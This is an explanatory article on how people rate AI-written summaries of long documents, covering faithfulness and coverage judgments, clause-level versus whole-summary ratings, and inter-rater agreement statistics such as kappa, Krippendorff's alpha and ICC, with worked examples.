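# Reliability and cost of human evaluation for summaries of long documents

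## Judging a summary against a long source

Language models now summarize research articles, government reports and whole novels, and researchers treat human judgment as the best check on the quality of those summaries. A person who judges a summary is a rater, and the document it summarizes is the source. When the source is a news story, a rater can compare the two texts in a few minutes. But a novel can take days to read, and much of the difficulty in this field arises because few people will spend that long checking a single page of text.

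### One evaluation from start to finish

In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) had raters judge summaries of science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. Raters first read the story, which took 20 to 40 minutes. Beside the story, the screen showed five questions about it, one of which was always "What is the plot of the story?", and three short summaries answering each question. Language models wrote two of the three summaries and a person wrote the other. Raters knew the summaries were a mix, but not which were which. With the story still on the screen to check against, they highlighted errors in each summary and gave it separate scores from 1 to 100 for correctness, coverage and overall quality.

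Three raters score the summaries of each story. A summary's score is the mean of their three ratings, and the score of a system (any model or person that writes summaries) is the mean over all its summaries. Over 100 questions on 20 stories, the human writers scored 94.1 for correctness and the better of the two models scored 45.4.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the procedure has hardly changed. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) still gave three raters a source and six anonymous summaries to score, this time from 1 to 5.

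### Faithfulness, coverage and coherence

Faithfulness, now the usual term for what Wang and colleagues called correctness, is the degree to which the source states or clearly implies what is in the summary. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for rating long summaries, uses the SQuALITY definition of a factual error: a statement that contradicts the source or is not "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it.

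A true statement in a summary still counts as an error if the source doesn't support it. The instructions that Krishna and colleagues gave their raters include a passage on vitamin C that lists citrus fruits, kiwifruit, broccoli and several other foods, but not apples. If a summary of that passage includes "Apple contains vitamin C", raters must mark the statement as an error, even though apples do contain vitamin C.

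Raters can disagree about what is "heavily implied", because what a passage implies depends on what its reader already knows. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. The summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament. A rater who knows that the jacket goes to the Masters winner sees full support, while another searches the article for the Masters and finds nothing. About 9% of the model-written sentences in the study needed this sort of outside knowledge, and Ding and colleagues gave them a separate label. Liu and colleagues instead allowed raters to consult outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. Two careful raters working under these different rules could disagree on quite a few sentences, so faithfulness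 scores from different studies aren't necessarily comparable.

Coverage is how much of the important content in the source the summary includes. Wang and colleagues asked whether a summary contained everything relevant to the question it answered. Liu and colleagues, who call it informativeness, asked about the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would think essential. Raters need to understand the source as a whole to judge coverage, because an omission leaves nothing in the summary for them to look up.

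A summary is coherent if it is logical and clear, so raters can judge coherence without the source. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the coherence of summaries of 100 new books without consulting the books. Raters marked each confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised. This took about 30 minutes per summary, although the books averaged 190,000 tokens (the word fragments language models process, each about three quarters of an English word). One rater asked how a character could marry his brother to a woman who was apparently their mother. The rater could spot this problem from the summary alone, but would need the book to find out who married whom. Judging faithfulness or coverage requires the source, and Chang and colleagues left faithfulness out of their evaluation because the books were too long.

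### Coarse and fine ratings

Suppose the source is a long engineering report about a bridge, and the summary runs as follows:

> The council closed the Harrow Street bridge in May after engineers found rust in its supports. Repairs will cost £4 million, traffic will use the ring road, and the bridge will reopen next spring.

A coarse rating is a single judgment of the whole summary, say on a scale from 0 to 5. Two raters can reasonably give the same summary different scores, such as a 4 from one who focuses on how much of it is right and a 2 from one who gives more weight to the mistakes.

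For a fine-grained rating, researchers first split the summary into units, which the rater judges one by one. A unit may be a sentence, a clause or a single claim. Krishna and colleagues found that sentences carried too much information, so they split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly yields clauses. The bridge summary has five units when split this way.

| Unit | What the source contains | Supported? |
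|---|---|---|
| The council closed the Harrow Street bridge in May | A closure on 9 March | No (0) |
| after engineers found rust in its supports | Rust in four supports | Yes (1) |
| Repairs will cost £4 million | An estimate of £4 million | Yes (1) |
| traffic will use the ring road | A diversion along the ring road | Yes (1) |
| and the bridge will reopen next spring | No reopening date | No (0) |

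The summary's score is the share of its units that the source supports. With n units and a judgment F of 0 or 1 for each,

score = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

which here gives 3/5, or 0.6. As with coarse ratings, the system's score is the mean over its summaries.

The score depends on how the summary is divided and how the units are weighted. The first unit fails because of one word, although the council did close the bridge. Units as small as single names and numbers would separate the true part from the false part, but Krishna and colleagues ruled them out as too expensive for long summaries. The formula also gives the ring road the same weight as the reopening date, although the two may not matter equally to a reader. A clause separated from its sentence can also lose its meaning, as when "its supports" appears without the noun that "its" refers to. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024)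 addressed this problem by having a language model rewrite each summary as a list of claims that make sense on their own, about 24 per summary.

Many datasets contain only a yes or no for the whole summary, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the answer "no". The bridge summary scores 0 under this rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, doubted that raters apply it. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four datasets. They then combined the judgments in two ways, by averaging them and by applying the strict rule, and compared each result with the human verdict on the whole summary. In two datasets, the human verdicts tracked the average better than the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five. Raters often seem to use "yes" to mean that a summary is mostly faithful.

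### How long the sources are

Krishna and colleagues call a summary long if it comes from a dataset whose summaries average at least 150 words. The averages below are theirs, except for the last row, which describes the recent fiction that Kim and colleagues used.

| Material | Source | Summary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 3,092 words | 205 words | 15 to 1 |
| SQuALITY (short stories) | 5,194 words | 227 words | 23 to 1 |
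| GovReport (government reports) | 7,551 words | 547 words | 14 to 1 |
| FABLES (books of fiction) | 121,467 tokens | 594 tokens | 204 to 1 |

For comparison, the news articles in CNN/DailyMail, for years a standard test of summarization, average about 800 words and their summaries about 60. If a SQuALITY story takes 20 to 40 minutes to read, a book of 121,000 tokens takes roughly six to twelve hours at the same pace, while its summary still takes a few minutes.

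Evidence for a unit may be anywhere in the source. Ding and colleagues found that locating it was the slowest part of the work, even though their documents were fairly short. Unsupported units take longer to check, because a rater can stop looking once they find the evidence but must read the whole report to be sure that a reopening date is missing. The full-length books in *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) average about 113,000 tokens. Its raters judged relevance and factual accuracy only for single paragraphs, because chapters and whole books were too long.

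### What the ratings are for

Researchers use ratings most visibly to rank systems. Liu and colleagues compared human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries scored higher on coverage and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. A single overall preference would have combined these qualities, and a hurried rater may well favor the smoother text.

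Ratings also serve to train summarizers. In the method of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people choose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the summarizer more likely to produce text that the reward model scores highly. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, extended this method to books. If people had to read the whole book first, each piece of training data would cost more than 50 times as much. The model therefore summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on, so that a person only had to judge one short step at a time.

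The remaining use of human ratings is to test automatic metrics, which are programs that score summaries without a person. People trust a metric when its scores match human ratings, but this match can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared five standard metrics with their raters' scores for overall quality. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match) when human and model summaries were pooled, but were close to zero among the model summaries alone. The metrics were therefore useless for choosing between models, even though they could distinguish human summaries from model summaries.

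More recent tests check for specific errors. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding unsupported statements in summaries of long novels, used 16 annotators with a background in Chinese language and literature. They had to identify the unsupported sentences and explain what was wrong with them.

Mistakes in the ratings affect the automatic judges and summarizers that rely on them. If raters accept a false sentence because the rest of the summary is fine, an automatic judge with the same leniency will look better than a strict one, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A summarizer trained on those ratings may learn that an occasional false sentence is not penalized.

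### Reliability and accuracy

A rating is reliable if other raters would give the same one, and accurate if it is correct. Researchers estimate reliability by measuring agreement, or how closely different raters' judgments of the same item match. They often report agreement as if it measured accuracy too.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Three raters who skim the bridge report might all accept the incorrect claim that the bridge "will reopen next spring", since bridges generally reopen after repairs. Something similar happens with real data. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, with summaries of only about two sentences, all five language models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. A human reviewer checked a sample of these against the sources and upheld 22 of 28 objections.

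Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, or the more confident person may have won, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

Measuring raters' accuracy requires items with a known answer. Krishna and colleagues altered clauses in good summaries, by swapping a name or inserting a negation, and asked applicants for the rating job to tell altered clauses from intact ones. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make unprompted, so even the 90% probably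 overstates how accurately raters would judge model-written summaries. Coverage is harder to test this way because readers can reasonably disagree about what was essential in the source.

### Reading, judging and hiring

A rater needs to read a source only once to judge several summaries of it. Wang and colleagues paid raters $8 to rate the summaries of one story, plus another $8 if they had not already read the story. They spread the cost of reading by having each reader rate 15 summaries. Krishna and colleagues suggested a similar division of time for coarse ratings of summaries of biomedical articles, with 15 minutes for reading the article, five for each of three summaries, and five at the end to adjust the scores against one another.

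Judging is a cost per summary, or per unit with fine ratings, and no amount of sharing a source among summaries will lower it.

Researchers also have to find qualified raters. Wang and colleagues chose old short stories partly because non-specialists cannot reliably judge summaries of technical documents. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 13 described expert raters as necessary and 20 described the work as slow, difficult or expensive. Liu and colleagues gave an entrance test to 787 people, and 167 passed, which meant only that their scores resembled those of an expert in the field. Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, so they did not have to pay for reading time, but they could use only books that their raters had chosen to read.

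## Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which raters gave the same judgment. With three raters, researchers report either the share of items on which everyone agrees or the average over the three possible pairs, which can differ considerably. Krishna and colleagues assigned three raters to each clause in summaries of SQuALITY stories, and all three agreed on 82% of the clauses. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average pair agreed on 88%. If the raters had flipped coins, all three would have agreed on 25% of clauses and the average pair on 50%.

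Percent agreement also depends on how common each answer is, so it can be high even when the ratings carry no information. Suppose 95% of the claims in a set of summaries are faithful. Two raters who mark every claim as faithful without opening the source will agree on all of them. If each rater instead marks a random 5% as unfaithful, they will still agree on about 90% of the claims.

### Correcting for chance

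Kappa statistics subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

The versions of kappa differ in how they calculate expected agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses how often each rater gave each label. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and pools all their labels into one set of frequencies. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, so expected agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 0.5.

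The choice matters most when errors are rare. Say two raters judge 100 claims:

| | Rater B: faithful | Rater B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: faithful | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: unfaithful | 4 | 2 |

Two raters agree on 92 of 100 claims, and each labels 94 claims faithful and 6 unfaithful. If they labeled at random at those rates, both would choose "faithful" 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and "unfaithful" 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so their expected agreement is about 0.887. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random raters choose each label equally often, is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.84.

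If errors are common, the raters might instead agree that 46 claims are faithful and 46 are unfaithful, and again disagree on 8, four in each direction. Expected agreement drops to 0.5, and both statistics come to 0.84. Cohen's kappa nearly triples even though the raters disagree as often as before.

A figure like 0.29 is partly an artifact of rare errors, and authors often dismiss it as such, but it also reflects a real problem. The two raters flagged 10 different claims between them and agreed on only 2, so a list of the errors in these summaries depends heavily on who made it. The disagreement matters less for a faithfulness score, which both raters put at 94%.

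Cohen's kappa is also unstable here because it depends on a handful of claims. If the raters had agreed that two of the eight disputed claims were unfaithful, one that only the first rater had marked unfaithful and one that only the second had, Cohen's kappa would have been 0.54 instead of 0.29. Randolph's kappa would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.88.

*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) shows that raters can agree on most sentences and still have a low Cohen's kappa. Two experts hired from each of three fields marked unsupported sentences in model-written summaries. The doctors, who judged summaries of biomedical articles, agreed on 93% of sentences but had a kappa of only 0.11. The linguists, who judged news, agreed on 91% with a kappa of 0.65. The attorneys, who judged legal bills, agreed on 79% with a kappa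 of 0.17.

Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low kappas to how few sentences contained errors, especially in the biomedical summaries. This explains the doctors' low kappa but not the attorneys'. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives about 0.92 for the biomedical summaries and about 0.75 for both the news and the bills. The linguists and the attorneys must therefore have flagged sentences at similar rates, so the attorneys' kappa is low because they disagreed more than the linguists did.

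Reporting both Fleiss' and Randolph's kappa is useful, and Krishna and colleagues do so for their clause judgments. On the stories in SQuALITY, Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and Randolph's was 0.76. On the biomedical articles from PubMed, they were 0.53 and 0.65, and all three raters agreed on 74% of clauses. These figures imply that the less common label made up over a third of the judgments on the stories but only about a quarter on the articles, which explains why the two kappas are further apart for the articles. But Randolph's kappa also fell, and its correction for chance doesn't depend on how common each label is. The raters therefore did disagree more about the biomedical summaries, even though all three had also worked on the stories.

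### Scores on a scale

The kappas above treat every disagreement alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, though, a 4 against a 5 is less serious than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha can do this too, and it works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha uses the kappa formula written in terms of disagreement. Expected disagreement is the disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole pool. The ordinal version of alpha counts ratings that are further apart as a bigger disagreement. For yes-or-no labels, alpha behaves much like Cohen's kappa. Alpha is 0.29 for the hundred claims with rare errors.

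Exact agreement and weighted kappa can differ widely. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of resident doctors scored summaries of 31 phone calls on eight qualities. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the weighted kappas averaged only 0.19. The individual kappas ranged from −0.23 to 1, probably because each doctor rated only eight or nine summaries.

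*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) reports several agreement measures for the same set of ratings, using much longer sources. These are financial reports averaging about 35,000 tokens, and the summaries combine figures from tables with explanations from the text. Three annotators rated claims from 1 to 5 on three questions.

| Question about the claim | All three scores identical | All within one point | Ordinal alpha |
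|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number right? | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Does the source support the interpretation? | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Does the source connect the number to the interpretation? | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The annotators gave identical scores most often on the connection between number and interpretation, but alpha is highest for the numbers. Their scores for the numbers differed on 30.5% of claims and were at least two points apart on 24% of claims, so most of these disagreements were large. Ordinal alpha gives large disagreements more weight.

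Gwet's AC2 is a newer statistic that is much less sensitive to lopsided ratings, because its expected agreement is low when most ratings fall in one category. For the hundred claims with rare errors, AC2 is 0.91. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored 20 hospital discharge summaries on 12 items, without seeing the patients' records. Overall, AC2 was 0.76 and alpha was 0.45. For the items on language and clarity, AC2 was 0.88 and alpha was 0.02.

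The high AC2 and the near-zero alpha are both correct. Nearly every discharge summary scored well on language, with an average of 87% of the maximum. AC2 was high because the physicians agreed that the writing was fine, but alpha was near zero because they showed almost no agreement about which summaries were better written than others. Bentheim and colleagues caution against relying on the high AC2, because items on which all summaries score well may not distinguish between them.

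### Intraclass correlation and PDSQI-9

Medical researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries, rather than from random noise or differences between raters.

Different versions of the ICC can give very different values for the same scores. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, a consistency ICC still shows perfect agreement, while an absolute-agreement ICC is lower because of the gap. Such gaps are common. In the study by Bentheim and colleagues, the most generous physician gave an average score of 87% and the strictest 75%. A consistency ICC is enough if every rater scores every summary, because a strict rater then lowers all the scores equally. If raters score different summaries, differences in strictness can change the ranking.

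An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. Averages are more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. For consistency, if the ICC of a single rater is r, then the ICC for the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the reliability of a single rater (r) is 0.5, the average of five raters has an ICC of 0.83. The same ratings can therefore look mediocre or excellent, depending on which figure is reported. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns experts who test AI systems for mental health, reports both the single-rater and average ICCs.

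PDSQI-9 is an instrument for rating model-written summaries of patient records on nine attributes, such as accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians tested it on summaries of notes with a median length of 2,971 words. The abstract describes inter-rater reliability as high, with an ICC of 0.867. This ICC measures consistency for the average of several raters. By the formula above, a single physician's ICC would be about 0.57 if each average included five physicians, or 0.48 if it included all seven.

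The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, but the abstract does not give its value. It is probably well below 0.867, because alpha describes individual ratings and counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The study's design also favored a high ICC, which rises when the summaries differ more from one another. The researchers wanted summaries of varying quality, so they instructed the models to put errors into many of them and gave the two weaker models only instructions of this kind. The same physicians would probably have had a lower ICC on uniformly good summaries.

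### Standard deviation

Krishna and colleagues also report the standard deviation of raters' scores. They calculate it for each summary on a 100-point scale, then average it over all the summaries. The result is easy to understand because it is in points, and it applies to both coarse and fine ratings, so they used it to compare the two.

However, a small standard deviation can hide disagreement. Suppose one rater of the bridge summary rejects only the clause about the closure in May, and another rejects only the clause about the reopening. Both give the summary 4/5, so the standard deviation is zero, although they disagree about two of the five clauses. The standard deviation also ignores how much the summaries differ. If raters give every summary about 80 points, the standard deviation will be tiny, but readers won't be able to tell from the scores which summary is better.

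Averaging raised measured agreement in the ratings that Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) collected to test automatic metrics in *LongDocFACTScore*. Three experts judged three sentences from each summary, and each expert's score for the summary was the share of sentences they accepted. On papers from the ArXiv dataset, alpha was 0.54 for single sentences and 0.70 for summary scores. On biomedical articles, it rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Some of this increase is legitimate, because random mistakes cancel out, but some may come from raters who rejected different sentences and ended up with the same total.

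### The bootstrap over raters

None of these statistics tell researchers how much the disagreement affects their results, such as a system's mean score or the correlation between an automatic metric and human ratings. Krishna and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, a method that repeats a calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. They arrange the ratings in a grid with a row for each summary and a column for each rater, and then proceed as follows:

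1. For one summary, draw three ratings at random from the three it received. The same rating can come up more than once, so 40, 60 and 80 might become 40, 40 and 80.
2. Make a fresh draw for each of the other summaries, until the new grid is full.
3. Calculate the mean score or the correlation from the new grid and save it.
4. Repeat the whole process many times.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the saved results. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

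Consider a system with just two summaries, one rated 40, 60 and 80 and the other rated 70 by everyone. Its mean score is 65. In the redrawn grids, the first summary's mean can be anything from 40 to 80, while the second's is always 70. The confidence interval for the system runs from 55 to 75. (Each extreme comes up in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7% of the time, so the 2.5% cut doesn't remove it.)

This interval reflects uncertainty from disagreement among these raters about these summaries. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of summaries, because every grid contains the same ones. Krishna and colleagues adapted the procedure from an earlier method that redrew summaries and systems. A study meant to generalize to new documents also needs that kind of redrawing.

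The bootstrap interval also leaves out mistakes that all the raters share. In the example, the second summary adds no uncertainty, even if all three raters overlooked the same error and the right score was 50. Differences in strictness are mostly left out as well. The bootstrap makes a new draw for every summary, so a strict rater is drawn more often for some summaries and less often for others, and this evens out over many summaries. A different team of raters, however, might be stricter about everything. Having only three raters also, by itself, makes the bootstrap understate the standard error of a mean score by about 18%. A narrow interval therefore means only that resampling the existing ratings would hardly change the result.

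### Agreement reported for long sources

Kim and colleagues could measure agreement on only two of their 26 books, because they had to find a second person who had already read the same novel. The two raters of each book agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.621. They disagreed on ten claims, and if they had agreed on three of those, kappa would have been roughly 0.73. Kim and colleagues also checked whether raters were consistent with themselves. They found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries that a rater judged, and the labels matched in every pair. This suggests that the raters weren't labeling arbitrarily, though someone who misremembers the plot will probably make the same mistake both times.

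The table lists these figures beside those from other studies. The lengths for PubMed, SQuALITY and the novels are averages for the whole dataset.

| Study | Source | What raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Stories, 5,194 words | Clauses | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.74, Randolph's 0.76 |
| Krishna and colleagues | Biomedical articles, 3,092 words | Clauses | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.53, Randolph's 0.65 |
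| Bishop and colleagues | Biomedical articles, 3,209 tokens | Sentences, against two short excerpts | 3 | Alpha 0.76 |
| Bishop and colleagues | ArXiv papers, 6,515 tokens | Sentences, against two short excerpts | 3 | Alpha 0.54 |
| Ramprasad and colleagues | Biomedical articles, under 4,096 tokens | Sentences | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.11 |
| Kim and colleagues | Novels, 121,467 tokens | Claims | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.62 |
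| *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* | Patient notes, 2,971 words | Whole summaries, nine attributes | 7 in total | ICC of averaged ratings 0.87 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Financial reports, about 35,000 tokens | Claims, against retrieved passages | 3 | Ordinal alpha 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Serialized Chinese novels | Whole summaries, four qualities | 3 | Ordinal alpha 0.73 to 0.84 |

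Ranking these rows would be a mistake, because the order depends on which kappa is used. By the kappas in the table, raters agreed more about SQuALITY stories (0.74) than about novels (0.62). But the raters of the novels chose from four labels, and their 91.3% agreement gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the stories. The order also reverses for the biomedical articles. Ramprasad and colleagues' doctors have by far the lowest kappa in the table, but their 93% agreement gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.86, well above the 0.65 that Krishna and colleagues found.

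The raters also did different tasks. For each sentence, Bishop and colleagues showed their experts two program-selected excerpts from the source, each one to three sentences long. Zhou and colleagues also showed retrieved passages instead of the full report. Raters who look at the same few sentences have less to disagree about than raters who each search a whole document. Bishop and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.82 for their own scores and 0.61 for Krishna and colleagues' summary scores on biomedical articles, where raters had considered the full article. The excerpts may explain part of that gap, but the summaries and raters were also different.

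Liu and colleagues calculated alpha after every 20 samples and reminded raters to recalibrate whenever it dropped below 0.70. They also excluded raters whose scores correlated too weakly with everyone else's, and calculated the published alphas from the remaining ratings. These alphas are all at least 0.70, as expected from this procedure, but they include some of the few available figures on coverage. In four of the five datasets, raters agreed more about how informative a summary was than about how faithful it was.

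Fixed cut-offs have the same problem as rankings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* uses the customary cut-offs, under which an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent and data with an alpha below 0.67 can't support conclusions. Zhou and colleagues' ratings would fail this test, as would Bishop and colleagues' sentence ratings for ArXiv papers. The ratings of the hundred claims with rare errors would also fail, but two raters who disagreed just as often would pass easily if half the claims were unfaithful. Whether raters pass therefore depends too much on how good the summaries are.

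Raters also disagree about summaries of short sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the sources were Reddit posts and the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, but the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons (±4 points). The raters they hired and trained agreed with them on 77%. With two options, 73% agreement is a Randolph's kappa of 0.46. Both groups were picking the better of two summaries, which leaves more room for taste than checking a claim against a source.

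Testing whether longer sources reduce agreement requires comparing sources of different lengths within one study, with the same raters and scale. The PDSQI-9 data allow this over a modest range, since the middle half of the patient notes ran from about 2,200 to 3,400 words. The physicians' scores for thoroughness (how fully a summary covered the patient's issues) spread further apart as the notes got longer, with a correlation of 0.26.

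## Rating the whole summary or one part at a time

Rating a whole summary is quicker than rating its parts, and most researchers ask for whole-summary ratings. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people judged long summaries. Raters scored or compared whole summaries in 37 of them, and judged sentences or other parts in only 6. Because no paper justified its choice of method and few reported agreement between raters, Krishna and colleagues tried both methods on the same summaries.

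### The LongEval experiment

The experiment covered 120 summaries of SQuALITY stories and biomedical articles from PubMed. People wrote some of the summaries, and two language models per dataset wrote the rest. The two models that summarized PubMed articles copied heavily, with 87% and 74% of the word pairs in their summaries also appearing in the article, compared with 54% in the human summaries. For half of these model summaries, the researchers therefore prevented the models from copying any run of six words, which lowered the share to about 54%.

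Three raters judged every summary by each method. For the fine ratings, they judged every clause. For the coarse ratings of the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused the correctness scores from 1 to 100 that Wang and colleagues had collected. For the articles, they hired three more people to score each summary from 0 to 5. The table gives the standard deviation across raters on a 100-point scale, averaged over the summaries.

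| Summaries | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Fine-grained ratings varied less in every row, but the advantage was small when the models couldn't copy from the source. This may be because a reworded clause takes more interpretation to judge than a copied one, which raters can check by finding the original sentence.

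Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On the stories, human writers came first and the simpler of the two models came last. On the articles with copying blocked, human writers again ranked above both models. This is only weak evidence that the methods measure the same thing, because each ranking had only three systems and the human writers were far ahead on the stories.

Besides the size of the unit, the two methods differed in who gave the ratings and what help the raters had. For the articles, using different raters was deliberate, because judging every clause might have influenced a rater's later view of the whole summary. But two of the three coarse raters had doctorates in biomedical fields, while the fine raters came from the group that had judged the stories, most of whom had studied subjects like English or education. The fine raters also saw source passages that a program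 had highlighted as possible evidence. The instructions for the coarse ratings don't mention highlighting. Raters who look at the same highlighted passages may agree more for that reason alone.

The scales differed too. On a scale from 0 to 5, each step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary 4 and the third gives it 5, the standard deviation is 9 or 12 points, depending on the formula. The coarse figures for PubMed are therefore about what we would expect if raters rarely differed by more than one step. The size of the steps can't explain the result for the stories, where the coarse scale had 100 points and the difference between the methods was largest.

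### What averaging does by itself

A fine score is an average of many judgments, and averages vary less than single judgments. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and a rater misjudges each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the rater's score is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points out of 100, almost exactly the figure for SQuALITY. With 80 clauses it would be half as large, although the rater would be no better at judging any of them.

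The drop from 18.5 to 6.8 may therefore come only from random mistakes cancelling out, so it doesn't show that people agree more about a clause than about a whole summary. The cancelling still helps anyone who needs a stable score, but the mistakes also bring the scores of good and bad summaries closer together. A rater who misjudges a tenth of all clauses will give a perfectly faithful summary 90 on average and a completely unfaithful one 10.

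Averaging over more clauses does not cancel out a rater's strictness. If one rater rejects every clause that the source only implies, and these make up 10% of each summary's clauses, that rater's scores will be 10 points lower however many clauses there are. Misreading the source has a similar effect, because a rater who confuses two characters may misjudge every clause about them.

The clause judgments from the experiment suggest that this happened. On SQuALITY, two raters disagreed about 12% of clauses on average. The variance of a single judgment is half of that, 0.06, so if the disagreements were independent, the standard deviation for a 20-clause summary would be √(0.06 / 20), or about 5.5 points. The expected figure should be even lower, because the average model-written summary of these stories has 19 sentences (Zhong and Litman, 2025, *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*), and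 many sentences have more than one clause. The actual standard deviation was 6.8 points, so a rater's deviations probably tended to go in the same direction within a summary.

A second result from the same experiment is a better argument for fine ratings. Krishna and colleagues correlated both kinds of rating with the scores of automatic metrics and used their bootstrap over raters to calculate confidence intervals. On PubMed, the average width of the interval fell from 0.35 with coarse ratings to 0.15 with fine ones. Rescaling or shifting scores doesn't change a correlation, so the intervals would not have narrowed if the fine scores had only been closer together. The fine scores must have ordered the summaries more consistently from one sample of raters to the next. Averaging probably helped here too, as did any advantage the highlights gave the fine raters.

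### Comparing the methods at equal cost

Coarse ratings take less time, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same total rater time and use more raters for the coarse one. Krishna and colleagues did not test this. The random error in a mean score shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so matching the precision of the fine ratings would have taken about 7.4 times as many coarse raters for the stories, since (18.5 / 6.8)² is 7.4. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the articles and only 1.6 for the articles with copying blocked. In each case, fine rating is more precise for the same rater time if it takes less than that many times as long as coarse rating.

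Long sources strengthen the case for fine ratings. Each additional coarse rater has to read the source first, whereas someone who has already read it can judge another ten clauses fairly quickly. But adding raters, unlike adding clauses, reduces the effect of any one person's strictness or misreading.

### A randomized comparison with physicians

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a better controlled experiment, though on a different kind of text. Six physicians rated 300 answers to 100 questions from patients. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from the language model Llama 3.1. The answers averaged between 106 and 170 tokens, and the raters judged them from medical knowledge instead of checking them against a source. The study therefore tests the rating method, but not how people cope with a long document.

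Three physicians rated each answer. Every physician used both methods, in alternating blocks and with the questions in random order, so differences between raters can't explain the results, as they might in LongEval. For a coarse rating, they said how far they agreed that the whole answer was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated risks. For fine ratings, they answered the same questions about up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely. For the fine ratings, they calculated it both from the separate sentences and from a verdict on the whole answer derived from its sentence ratings.

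| What raters judged | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Fine-grained ratings raised agreement on correctness, lowered it sharply on relevance, and had no clear effect on risks. Averaging can't explain the gain on correctness, because one of the two figures comes from single sentences, and for the other, an answer failed if any of its sentences was incorrect.

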